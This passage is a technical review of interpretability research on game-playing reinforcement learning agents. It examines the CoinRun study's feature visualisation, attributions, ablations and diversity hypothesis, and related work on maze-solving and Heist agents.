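Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already reported a similar failure with a DQN agent on Atari. They optimised an image to activate a chosen output, blurring it between steps, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly shifting, rotating, scaling and cropping it. The resulting images activated the output strongly but looked nothing like the game. The Atari model zoo had slightly more success. One image for Rainbow, a more elaborate version of DQN, seemed to show the seabed and the submarine's location in Seaquest, but the images for plain DQN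 were not interpretable.

The CoinRun researchers tried several remedies:

- They shifted the image by larger or smaller random amounts between steps, which favours patterns that don't depend on exact alignment. They considered rotation and scaling less suitable, because objects in CoinRun don't rotate or change size.
- They penalised strong activations in the first layer, because the clouds tended towards extreme colours such as pure red or black. This shrank the areas of extreme colour but didn't reveal any objects.
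- They changed the target from a single channel to an NMF direction, or to a "caricature", an image that exaggerates the activations of a real frame.
- They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics. They also tried adding noise to the frames and, briefly, adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network.

None of this noticeably improved the images. The researchers think this is because CoinRun requires little visual ability. A network can recognise a coin by a small arrangement of pixels that hardly anything else in the game shares. Many meaningless images also contain that arrangement, and gradient ascent finds those. This explanation fits the finding that a few positions account for most of the attribution, but the researchers didn't test it directly. Retraining with random graphics could have tested it if the change had made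 such shortcuts useless, but the researchers believe shortcuts still worked in the modified game.

Rupprecht and colleagues obtained readable images by restricting the search to plausible frames. They trained an autoencoder on 10,000 frames from the agent's play to rebuild each frame from 100 numbers. They adjusted these numbers, instead of the pixels, until the agent's outputs had the property they wanted. To check what the rebuilt frames left out, they had agents play using them. In Pong, the average score was 14 with either real or rebuilt frames, but in Q*bert it fell from 64 with real frames to 31 with rebuilt ones.

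In Seaquest, they searched for frames in which a given action had a high value. Many of these frames showed low oxygen, whichever action they chose, although going up is the only sensible move when oxygen is low. They concluded that the agent hadn't learned to surface in time. They then watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation. This method visualised the agent's outputs, but the same search could find frames that activate a hidden direction.

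### When the strongest examples mislead

Suppose a direction responds to platforms with a strength of 1, and a buzzsaw on the platform adds another 0.5. In a sample of frames, the direction is active at 1,000 positions, of which 980 show a platform without a buzzsaw and 20 show a platform with one. The ten strongest examples all show buzzsaws, so someone who looked only at those would probably mislabel the direction "buzzsaw".

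Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the CoinRun study, described a case like this in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). All the dataset examples for the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contain buzzsaws, but in the recorded episodes the direction is often active on platforms without them. Anyone who took it for a buzzsaw detector would misread a negative attribution on one of these platforms as a response to a hazard.

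Researchers have also found in other networks that the strongest examples can mislead. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels units in image classifiers automatically. Its labels fit the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to them. Labels for simple concepts such as colours fit these wider samples better than labels for complex ones. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), one neuron's highest activations come from snow and its lower ones from dogs. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a network with a known bias that shows up in examples from the middle of the activation range but not in the strongest ones. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) adds that someone could deliberately build a network whose strongest natural examples are misleading.

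The sample of inputs also affects which pattern people see. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took the ten sentences that most activated a unit in the language model BERT and asked two annotators to look for a shared pattern. For one unit, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs in a collection of online questions, descriptions of dated historical events in Wikipedia, and descriptions of people taking things out of pockets and bags in novels. On average, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

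Bolukbasi and colleagues also included two controls: randomly chosen sentences and random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the network. A similar control for CoinRun would mix the real directions with random ones and have people label both without knowing which is which.

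CoinRun generates all its levels from the same few kinds of object, so different samples of ordinary play should give similar examples. The labels are less reliable when the game changes. jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with the coin in random places. Coins then appeared among the examples for several directions, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco called this result "somewhat inconclusive". The new frames changed both the directions and the examples, so the result doesn't show whether the original coin direction had a misleading label.

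Naming from the strongest examples remains common. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes it as the method of earlier work on sparse autoencoders. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead checks each feature of a game-playing agent against every decision on which the feature is active. If $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $c = 1$ when a concept is present, the precision is

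$$\text{Prec}(j,c) = P(c = 1 \mid z_j > 0)$$

In the platform example, the precision of "buzzsaw" is only 2%, although its share among the top ten examples is 100%. One could also calculate precision for CoinRun, because the game's program tracks where every buzzsaw is. But precision counts weak activations as much as strong ones, so it is best to calculate it for several ranges of activation strength.

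The position-by-position examples partly serve as the same kind of check. They can include weaker responses that the ordinary examples miss, because the strongest activation at one position may be far below the maximum for the whole screen.

### Coloured attributions over a whole episode

After naming the directions, the CoinRun researchers built an interface for replaying episodes. It gives each direction a colour and draws its attributions over the frame, with positive and negative ones in separate panels. Larger patches of colour mean stronger attributions, and the legend shows dataset examples for each direction. The interface also includes a timeline of the episode, the network's outputs and the sampled action. A viewer can go to the moment when the value estimate drops and see which direction accounts for it.

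In a typical episode, obstacles, enemies and coins all contribute to the value estimate.

### Three failed levels

The agent fails roughly 1 in 200 levels. The researchers examined a few of these failures and could usually work out what had gone wrong. They published three, which they describe as cherry-picked.

In one level, the character is in mid-air when a moving enemy hides a buzzsaw from view. The agent steers too far to the right, and the buzzsaw reappears too late for the agent to avoid a collision. In another, the character is standing on a box when the agent presses down, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to delay a jump. Pressing down makes the character step off the box, and it lands on an enemy. In the third, the character is jumping towards a platform that moves below the bottom of the screen, and the agent doesn't steer far enough to the right to land on it.

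The researchers blame most such failures on the agent's lack of memory, often combined with an unlucky draw of actions. The network's outputs depend only on the current frame, so a fully hidden buzzsaw can't affect them. It is less certain that the agent would have survived if the buzzsaw had stayed visible. One could test this by restarting the level from the same moment many times, with and without the enemy hiding the buzzsaw, and comparing how often the character dies. Repeated runs would also show how much bad luck contributed. The researchers didn't report any such tests.

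The explanation of the second failure is weaker because it relies on an assumption about what the agent was trying to do. The action probabilities would at least show whether down was a likely action or an unlikely one that happened to be sampled.

At 1 failure in 200, a run of 10,000 levels produces about 50 failures. Three selected cases can't show how common each cause is.

### Searching for surprising moments

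Failed levels reveal only the mistakes that cost the agent the coin. To find others, the researchers looked for timesteps with an unusually high or low generalized advantage estimate (GAE), which PPO also uses during training. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, build it from the change in the value estimate at each step:

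$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

This is positive if the step turned out better than the value function predicted and negative if it turned out worse. GAE adds up the current and later values of $\delta$, with less weight on the later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Only the next step counts when $\lambda = 0$, while at $\lambda = 1$ the sum is the total discounted reward that followed, minus the original estimate. The researchers used the same settings as in training, $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so a surprise 13 timesteps later counts about half as much as an immediate one.

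An extreme GAE can mean that something unexpected happened or that the value estimate was wrong, and the pattern over time helps distinguish the two. If the estimate is steady at 94%, falls to 85% for one frame, and then returns to 94%, $\delta$ is −9 points on the step into the odd frame and +9 on the step out, ignoring the slight discount from $\gamma$. The odd frame has a GAE of +9, while the frame before it has $-9 + 0.95 \times 9 = -0.45$. A brief error therefore stands out in only one frame. If the character instead dies when the estimate is 94%, the last action has a GAE of −94 points, and the action ten steps earlier still has about −56.

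This search is less suited to finding errors that last. If a shape in the background raised the value estimate for a hundred frames, only the frames near the start and end of that period would stand out.

### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

The researchers used this search and the interface to find two frames on which the network responded to an object that wasn't there. They call these responses hallucinations.

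At one point, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single timestep. The attributions pointed to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. The shape activated the coin direction, and it could have raised the estimate by making the end of the level seem closer, without raising the estimated chance of success. Because of discounting, a coin the agent is certain to reach has a value of 95% when it is about 51 timesteps away and 98% when it is about 20 away.

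In the other frame, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. The buzzsaw direction responded to the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the attribution was larger around the character, so the researchers concluded that the character was the main cause of the drop.

That conclusion relies on attributions, which were especially hard to trust on this frame and don't predict the effect of removing a response. One could test it directly by changing the character's colour or the background on that frame and running the network again. For the false coin, one could remove the yellow-brown shape and the wall separately to see whether the wall contributed. The researchers didn't report either test, so both explanations are based on single frames.

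The researchers say both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. But the policy also depends on layer 2b, so a longer false response there could affect the agent's moves.

The researchers tested two of the directions, those for buzzsaws and for enemies moving left, over thousands of levels by editing the network's weights to remove them. These tests give evidence about whether the agent needs the directions to avoid those hazards, but they don't explain what happened in the individual failures and false detections.

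## Removing a direction from the network to test it

The CoinRun researchers found their directions through the value function, which the agent doesn't use to choose its moves. A buzzsaw direction could therefore account for large drops in the value estimate without helping the agent avoid buzzsaws. To test whether it did help, the researchers used ablation, which means removing part of a network to see what changes. They removed the direction, let the edited agent play, and counted its deaths by cause.

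### Projecting the direction out

At each position, layer 2b produces a vector $a$ of 32 activations, one per channel, and a direction $v$ is also a vector of 32 numbers. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes the part of $a$ that points along $v$ and keeps the rest. Take a layer with two channels and $v = (3,4)$. Then $\lVert v\rVert^2 = 25$ and

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

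The activation $(5,0)$ has a dot product of 15 with $v$, so the part along $v$ is $\tfrac{15}{25}(3,4) = (1.8, 2.4)$. Subtracting it leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, whose dot product with $v$ is zero.

The researchers built this projection into the weights of the next convolutional layer, 3a. For each of the 25 offsets in its 5×5 filters, this layer has a 32×32 matrix $K$ that turns input channels into output channels by computing $K^{\top}a$. Replacing $K$ with $PK$ gives

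$$(PK)^{\top}a = K^{\top}Pa$$

because $P$ is symmetric. The edited layer does what the original layer would do if $v$ were missing from its input. The researchers didn't retrain the network. Since no connection skips layer 3a, the edit affects both the policy and the value estimate, at every position and on every frame.

Strictly, the projection acts on pooled activations, because a pooling step lies between layers 2b and 3a. Pooling treats each channel separately, so projecting before pooling would give the same result if $v$ is a single channel, but a slightly different one if $v$ mixes several channels.

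### When directions overlap

Suppose that the two-channel layer also has a coin direction, $w = (1,0)$. The activation $(5,0)$ is then a strong response to a coin, and NMF would give $v$ a strength of zero there. The projection still reduces the first channel from 5 to 3.2 and changes the second from 0 to −2.4, a value that a ReLU layer can't produce. NMF directions have no negative weights, so any two that share a channel point partly the same way, and projecting out one also removes part of the other.

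A slanted projection avoids this. The matrix $I - vd^{\top}$ with $d = (0, \tfrac14)$ maps $v$ to zero and leaves $(5,0)$ unchanged, because $d$ is perpendicular to the coin direction. But the researcher has to decide in advance which other directions to leave unchanged.

Overlap was a minor problem in CoinRun because the directions were close to single channels. For $v = (1, 0.1)$, the original projection turns $(5,0)$ into about $(0.05, -0.50)$ and $(0,5)$ into about $(-0.50, 4.95)$, so it almost deletes the first channel and barely changes the second. The researchers describe their edit as roughly equivalent to zeroing the weights that read one channel. The results below therefore come from removing two channels rather than mixtures of channels.

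### Which hazards killed the edited agents

The researchers made one agent without the buzzsaw direction and another without the direction for enemies moving left. Each agent played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, grouped by the object that killed the character.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
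| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 13.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 6.09 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common and barely changed the other kinds of failure. Removing the enemy direction made deaths from left-moving enemies about 29 times as common, while the number of levels with buzzsaw deaths went from 37 to 36. Each edit serves as a control for the other. If removing any highly active direction made the agent play worse in general, both edits should have increased both kinds of death.

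The researchers didn't report removing other channels, or arbitrary mixtures of channels, as a further control. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) includes such a control for image classifiers, comparing the removal of single units with the removal of random directions, obtained by rotating the space of activations. Removing a unit caused damage that was more concentrated on particular classes, but the difference in overall accuracy was small. Damage to one class can almost disappear in an average, which is a good reason to count failures separately for each hazard.

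A general collapse in play is harder to interpret. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained game-playing agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. In the simplest version of Pong, the agents used as few as one to three of the 64 units in the first dense layer. In four games, removing the active units reduced play to the level of random moves. The agents needed those units, but the collapse doesn't show what the units responded to.

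Ablation is still necessary because neither how often a direction is active nor how clear its label is reliably shows how important it is. *Prism* (2026) examines a Go-playing agent that assigns each board state to one of a fixed set of concepts. Removing the most common concept, which covered 33.0% of states, lowered the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo by 9.4 percentage points. Removing another, which covered only 15.4%, lowered it by 48.2 points. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that in convolutional image classifiers, removing channels that responded selectively to one class did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

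### Enemies that turn round

After the enemy edit, the agent also died to enemies moving right in 97 levels, up from 12. Chance can't plausibly explain an increase that large. The researchers concluded that their edits had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, which is correct only if the 85 extra deaths count as part of the blindness the edit was meant to cause.

They may well belong to it, because moving enemies can change direction, as the researchers noted. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the enemies in the Procgen version pace back and forth. An enemy could be walking left when the agent should react, then turn and hit the character while walking right. About 16% of the extra deaths from enemies would have to involve such a turn.

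The increase could also be a side effect. The removed channel may respond weakly to enemies moving right, or an agent that reacts late to one enemy may land in front of another. To separate these explanations, one could log each enemy's direction and count only deaths caused by enemies that had moved right since they came into view. If those enemies killed the edited agent no more often than the original, turning would account for the increase. One could also stop enemies from turning and repeat the test. The researchers reported neither test, so turning remains plausible but untested.

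### How blind the edited agent was

With the buzzsaw direction removed, the agent still completed 87% of levels. But an agent that couldn't see buzzsaws would also complete many levels, since some have no buzzsaw in the way and in others the character gets past the buzzsaws by luck as it runs and jumps. To measure the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws, the researchers made them invisible and had the original agent play another 10,000 levels. It died on buzzsaws in 32.20% of those levels.

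Invisible buzzsaws therefore raised these deaths by $32.20 - 0.37 = 31.83$ percentage points, and the edit raised them by $12.76 - 0.37 = 12.39$, or about 39% as much. The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit, and by this measure they reached at most around 50% blindness to buzzsaws before the agent's other abilities suffered.

These percentages don't measure the share of buzzsaws that the agent failed to see, because hitting one is enough to fail a level. If levels contain several buzzsaws, the edited agent may have failed to see well under 39% of them. For example, an agent that independently fails to see each buzzsaw 22% of the time, and hits every one it doesn't see, would fail $1 - 0.78^2 \approx 39\%$ of levels with two buzzsaws.

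The gap between 12.76% and 32.20% shows that the agent has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. If a buzzsaw affected only the removed channel, layer 3a of the edited network would receive the same input whether or not the buzzsaw was visible, and the two agents would die equally often. All information about the frame passes through layer 2b, so the remaining information about buzzsaws must reach the later layers through its other channels. Those channels already carried this information before the edit, because they come before the edited weights and respond to any given frame exactly as they did in the original network.

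Also removing the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", for example, might make the agent worse at landing on platforms. This would fit the difficulty of getting past 50% without harming other abilities.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a systematic way to find such backups in language models. The method first removes a known component, then looks for other components whose removal now matters more than before. In CoinRun, one could remove each of the other channels in turn from both the original and the edited agent. A channel is a backup if removing it has little effect on the original agent but causes many more buzzsaw deaths in the edited one.

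### What to put in place of an activation

Removing an activation means replacing it with another value, and the result depends on which value is used. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at the 1% of positions that contain a buzzsaw and 0 everywhere else.

| Type of ablation | Replacement | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | the average over many frames | 0.04 |
| Resample | the value from another frame | usually 0, sometimes 4 |
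| Optimal | the constant that changes the outputs least | found by search |

The CoinRun edit is close to zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and may not be neutral for the network. In the example, zero is the channel's normal response to an empty position. Setting it to zero at a buzzsaw therefore removes information and also sends the later layers a false signal, the same value this channel would give if the way were clear. For other directions, the false signal could concern something unrelated to the object being tested. The coin direction also responds to the velocity square, so zeroing it would lower the speed signal that the rest of the network receives when the character is running at full speed.

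Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts false or contradictory information. They want to measure a component's importance by the damage from deletion alone, so they search for the replacement constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. They tested it on the language model GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model should complete with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. None of the four replacements contains information about the current input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing.

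The CoinRun figures may be inflated in the same way. The edit may have given the agent a false sign that the way was clear, and an agent that simply had no information about buzzsaws might play more safely. But general confusion probably doesn't explain the extra deaths, since almost all of them were on buzzsaws.

Mean ablation suits a channel that is always active, for which zero would be an extreme value. In the buzzsaw channel, it would create a faint response everywhere, even in open sky, which doesn't happen in any real frame. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its mean damaged their classifiers more than setting it to zero, so they used zero.

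Resample ablation uses only values that the channel produces, but it puts them in the wrong frame. It would sometimes insert the channel's response to a buzzsaw when the agent faces empty ground. If the agent then jumped and landed on an enemy, the death would count as an enemy failure, and the channel would seem to help the agent handle enemies.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these methods on one scale. They compare a unit's activation on an input, $a(x)$, with its activation on a partner input that differs in one respect, $a(x')$. Replacing the activation with $r$ then gives a dose of

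$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - r)}{a(x') - a(x)} \qquad \text{where } m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}$$

A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 inverts it. For a position with a buzzsaw, the partner is the same position without one. Here $a(x) = 4$ and $a(x') = 0$, so the midpoint is $m = 2$. Zero ablation gives $\lambda = -1$, which fully inverts the signal, and mean ablation gives $\lambda = -0.98$, which is nearly the same. Only replacing the activation with 2 would be neutral between "buzzsaw" and "no buzzsaw".

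A single ablation tests only one intervention strength, so it can't show whether the effect grows steadily or appears suddenly. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength in four language models and found that 68 of 81 later directions responded roughly linearly. One could do the same in CoinRun by replacing $P$ with $I - s\,vv^{\top}/\lVert v\rVert^2$, raising $s$ from 0 to 1, and counting buzzsaw deaths at each step.

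Ablation can also understate a direction's importance, because later components may change their output and make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines such cases and argues that many of these components were already working against the removed signal, so removing it also weakens their opposition. Later layers of the CoinRun network might contain such components, but they couldn't by themselves explain why the agent was not completely blind to buzzsaws after the ablation, because they would need some remaining trace of the buzzsaw to respond to.

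Any of these replacements can also put the network in a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both natural. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Such a state is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, which may happen to produce the behaviour the researcher expected.

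The buzzsaw edit creates such a mismatch because it removes the main channel that responds to buzzsaws but leaves others active. Some of the extra deaths could therefore come from an abnormal internal state rather than from failing to detect buzzsaws. Comparing the activations of layer 3a after the edit with those from ordinary play would show how unusual that state is. Making buzzsaws invisible causes much less of this problem, since most of the resulting frames look like ordinary frames without buzzsaws, but it can't show which channels the agent uses to detect them.

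## When a network has separate directions for objects

Both ablations relied on layer 2b having one channel that responds mostly to buzzsaws and another that responds mostly to enemies moving left. PPO trains a network only to play well, and a network might play just as well with each object represented across twenty channels, or with several objects sharing one.

NMF can find separate objects only if each object has its own direction. In other agents, an object's direction is spread across many channels, several objects share one direction, or the directions represent something other than objects.

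### The diversity hypothesis

The interpretable features in CoinRun describe where objects are, which is also what the level generator randomises. The researchers suspected that the two are connected. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network tends to develop interpretable features at some level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, but practically endless layouts. This would explain why the interpretable features were in layer 2b and not in the earlier or later layers.

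One of the hypothesis's two claims is that interpretable features require diversity. People can interpret a feature only if it responds to the same kind of thing in many situations, and training on a few levels doesn't favour such features. For example, if an oddly shaped hill appears in only one level, 40 steps before the coin, it predicts the reward as well as the coin does.

The other claim is that diversity is usually enough to produce interpretable features. The researchers don't expect this to always hold, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. For example, randomising the colour of the sky wouldn't give the network a useful sky detector. But they think a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalization, so adding it should usually produce general features, which people can interpret.

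Retraining the network with randomly generated graphics didn't make the synthesised images any clearer, which complicates this claim. The researchers suggest that what counts as diverse may depend on what the task requires. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because one can explain any failure by saying the task didn't require the feature. They also list the definitions of "interpretable feature" and "level of abstraction" as open questions, and speculate that very large networks might develop interpretable features without diversity.

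### Training on 100 to 100,000 levels

To test the hypothesis, the researchers varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. They built the usual interface, with eight features, for each network. Two researchers then scored the features independently, without being shown the number of levels. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same objects and if its attributions to the value function made sense, which ruled out background objects. The scores must have included partial credit, because one network received 52.5%, or 4.2 out of eight features.

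Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels. The next table shows how the networks did on new levels and how the researchers scored their features. The mean covers four scores, one from each researcher for each network.

| Training levels | New levels completed (two networks) | Mean interpretability score | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
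| 300 | 67%, 68% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

When the network was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. This suggests that the network had memorised how many timesteps remained.

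Generalization and interpretability both improved with more training levels, but mostly over different ranges. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the completion rate on new levels rose by 11 percentage points, while the interpretability score didn't rise. Between 10,000 and 30,000, the completion rate rose by about 1 point and the interpretability score by 17. An agent's success on new levels is therefore only a rough guide to how interpretable its features are.

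The scores are also noisy. One researcher gave a network 52.5%, and the other gave the same network 8.75%. The researchers admit that they weren't fully blind, since a smooth value graph reveals that a network was trained on few levels. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. They call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

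Another problem is that the scoring rule penalises features that focus on the background, which a network that has memorised its levels is likely to use. The score therefore partly measures memorisation, and it would fall with fewer training levels even if people found the features just as easy to describe. Factoring attributions to the value function could also hide object detectors. A network trained on 100 levels might have a channel for buzzsaws that affects its jumps but hardly affects a value estimate based on remembered timing. Training a probe for each kind of object would show whether layer 2b carries the information anyway.

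The experiment also can't separate the effects of diversity and generalization, because both increased with the number of levels. One could keep the number of levels at 300, improve generalization another way, such as by randomly silencing units during training, and see whether the features become more readable.

Later work has tested only part of the hypothesis. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found that the performance gap between training levels and new levels approached zero at around 1,000 training levels in all of its games. In CoinRun, networks trained on 1,000 levels still failed about a quarter of new ones, so the number of levels needed depends on the game. These results support the link between diversity and generalization, but do not show whether the features were interpretable.

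### Why the third convolutional layer

Layer 2b is the third of five convolutional layers. The diversity hypothesis attributes its readable features to what the level generator randomises, but the size of the image patch that each position draws on may also matter. Based on the network's filter and pooling sizes, this patch is 7 pixels wide in layer 1a, 16 in 2a, 24 in 2b and 42 in 3a. In layer 4a, a position near the centre draws on the whole 64-pixel frame. A 7-pixel patch may hold only part of an object, while a 42-pixel patch will often hold several.

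The two explanations lead to different predictions. Randomising the game's rules, such as which objects are deadly, should make later layers more readable if diversity is the cause. If patch size is the cause, changing the filter sizes should move the object detectors to another layer, even with the same levels. The researchers reported neither test.

The architecture affects where the detectors appear. Reducing the number of convolutional layers from twelve to five concentrated the detectors in layer 2b. The researchers also added dense layers so that more of the processing could happen after the visual stage.

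The researchers also changed the pooling to make gradients smoother, using 2×2 windows that don't overlap. IMPALA pools over 3×3 windows that move two positions at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap. Each position belongs to one, two or four windows, depending on where it lies, and positions in more windows collect gradients from more places. This can produce a grid pattern in the attributions that is unrelated to the frame.

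They also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a window, with L2 pooling:

$$\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2}$$

Suppose the activations in a window are 3, 4, 0 and 0. Max pooling gives 4, with a gradient of 1 for the second activation and 0 for the others. If the first activation rises slightly above 4, the entire gradient switches to it. L2 pooling gives 5, with gradients of 0.6 and 0.8 for the two active positions, and these change gradually as the activations change. Smooth gradients make attributions easier to read, but they don't by themselves give each object its own channel.

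### Eleven channels for the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that hadn't been simplified to make it easier to interpret. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in Procgen mazes. Its network has 15 convolutional layers with residual connections. Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through, with 128 channels on a 16×16 grid. It has 32,768 activations, the same number as layer 2b in CoinRun.

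Researchers placed cheese at different points in the same maze and found 11 channels whose activations moved with it. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the activations with those from another maze and checked whether the most probable action changed at a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

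The 11% shows that the channels also carry some other information, such as the layout of the maze. 100% isn't the right comparison for the 40%, because moving the cheese doesn't always change which way the agent should go.

Mini and colleagues also tried to create a false cheese. They set a single activation in one of the channels to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they used the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target square:

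$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

Averaged over all the squares of 13×13 mazes without cheese, this mean probability per step was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. Over a ten-step path, that difference roughly doubles the chance of taking exactly that path, from 1.3% to 2.6%. But the figures don't measure the effect of the edits alone, because the unedited agent already tends to reach squares on the way to the top right corner.

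Placing real cheese on a square drew the agent there more reliably than either edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese, much as the CoinRun agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

If the 11 channels rise and fall together, NMF would probably combine them into one cheese direction, which is more than it did in CoinRun. Because this layer can also produce negative values, the activations would need some preparation, such as splitting them into positive and negative parts, as the CoinRun researchers did with attributions. Removing the combined direction would remove what the 11 channels have in common, but not the differences between them or the cheese information elsewhere in the network.

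The agent is also relevant to the diversity hypothesis. During training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares at the top right, yet the channels track it anywhere in the maze. Because convolutional filters are the same at every position, a detector learned in one corner can work everywhere. Training may therefore produce a general detector for an object without varying the object's location, as long as its surroundings vary.

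*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) identified features for walls and pathways in another maze-solving network. It also found a bias towards the top right corner.

### Shared channels for three keys and a gem

In the Procgen game Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, which open locks on the way to a gem. The order is always blue, green, red, then the gem. A master's student at the University of Cape Town trained an agent with a five-layer network modelled on the CoinRun network. The small network didn't learn the game from a fixed set of levels, so the student trained the agent on unlimited levels, and it mastered the game.

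To compare the responses to the four items, the student recorded the agent walking through a T-shaped maze and swapped the item at the end of one arm while keeping everything else the same. The same channels were active for all four items, at different levels. During the walk, a channel's average activation for one item rose and fell almost in parallel with its average for another, with correlations averaging 0.96 in layer 3a and 0.93 in layer 4a.

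The student also trained linear probes on each layer to predict which item the agent should collect next and which direction it should move.

| Layer | Next item | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First dense | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second dense | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Third dense | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The convolutional layers carry the most information about the item, and the dense layers gradually lose it. The probe's 20% result for layer 1a is puzzling because five of the layer's channels each identified the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five did the same for the red key, and three did for the gem. A probe with access to the whole layer could have used those channels, so the result may reflect how the probe was trained.

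High probe accuracy doesn't mean that each item has its own direction. Suppose a layer has two channels, and the four items produce these activations:

$$(2,1) \qquad (4,2) \qquad (6,3) \qquad (8,4)$$

All four items lie along the direction $(2,1)$, with strengths $s$ of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A linear probe can still distinguish them by giving item $k$ the score $ks - k^2/2$, which is highest for the $k$ closest to $s$. At $s = 3$, the scores are 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4, so the probe correctly picks item 3.

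NMF would return a single direction here, with zero reconstruction error. Someone who labelled that direction from its strongest examples would name it after item 4 and miss the other three. In the real network, the differences between items may vary from channel to channel, which could let NMF separate them.

The student also trained sparse autoencoders on layers 3a and 4a, with four times as many features as channels, but they didn't find a separate feature for each item. The agent played about as well with the rebuilt activations as with the real ones, so the autoencoders hadn't lost anything important. But they would be expected to fail to separate the items in the two-channel example too, because the penalty depends on the total strength of the active features, and rebuilding $(6,3)$ takes the same total strength whether item 3 has its own feature or shares one with the other items.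 The result therefore fits an encoding by level, but it doesn't rule out that the network distinguishes the items in a way that the penalty doesn't favor separating.

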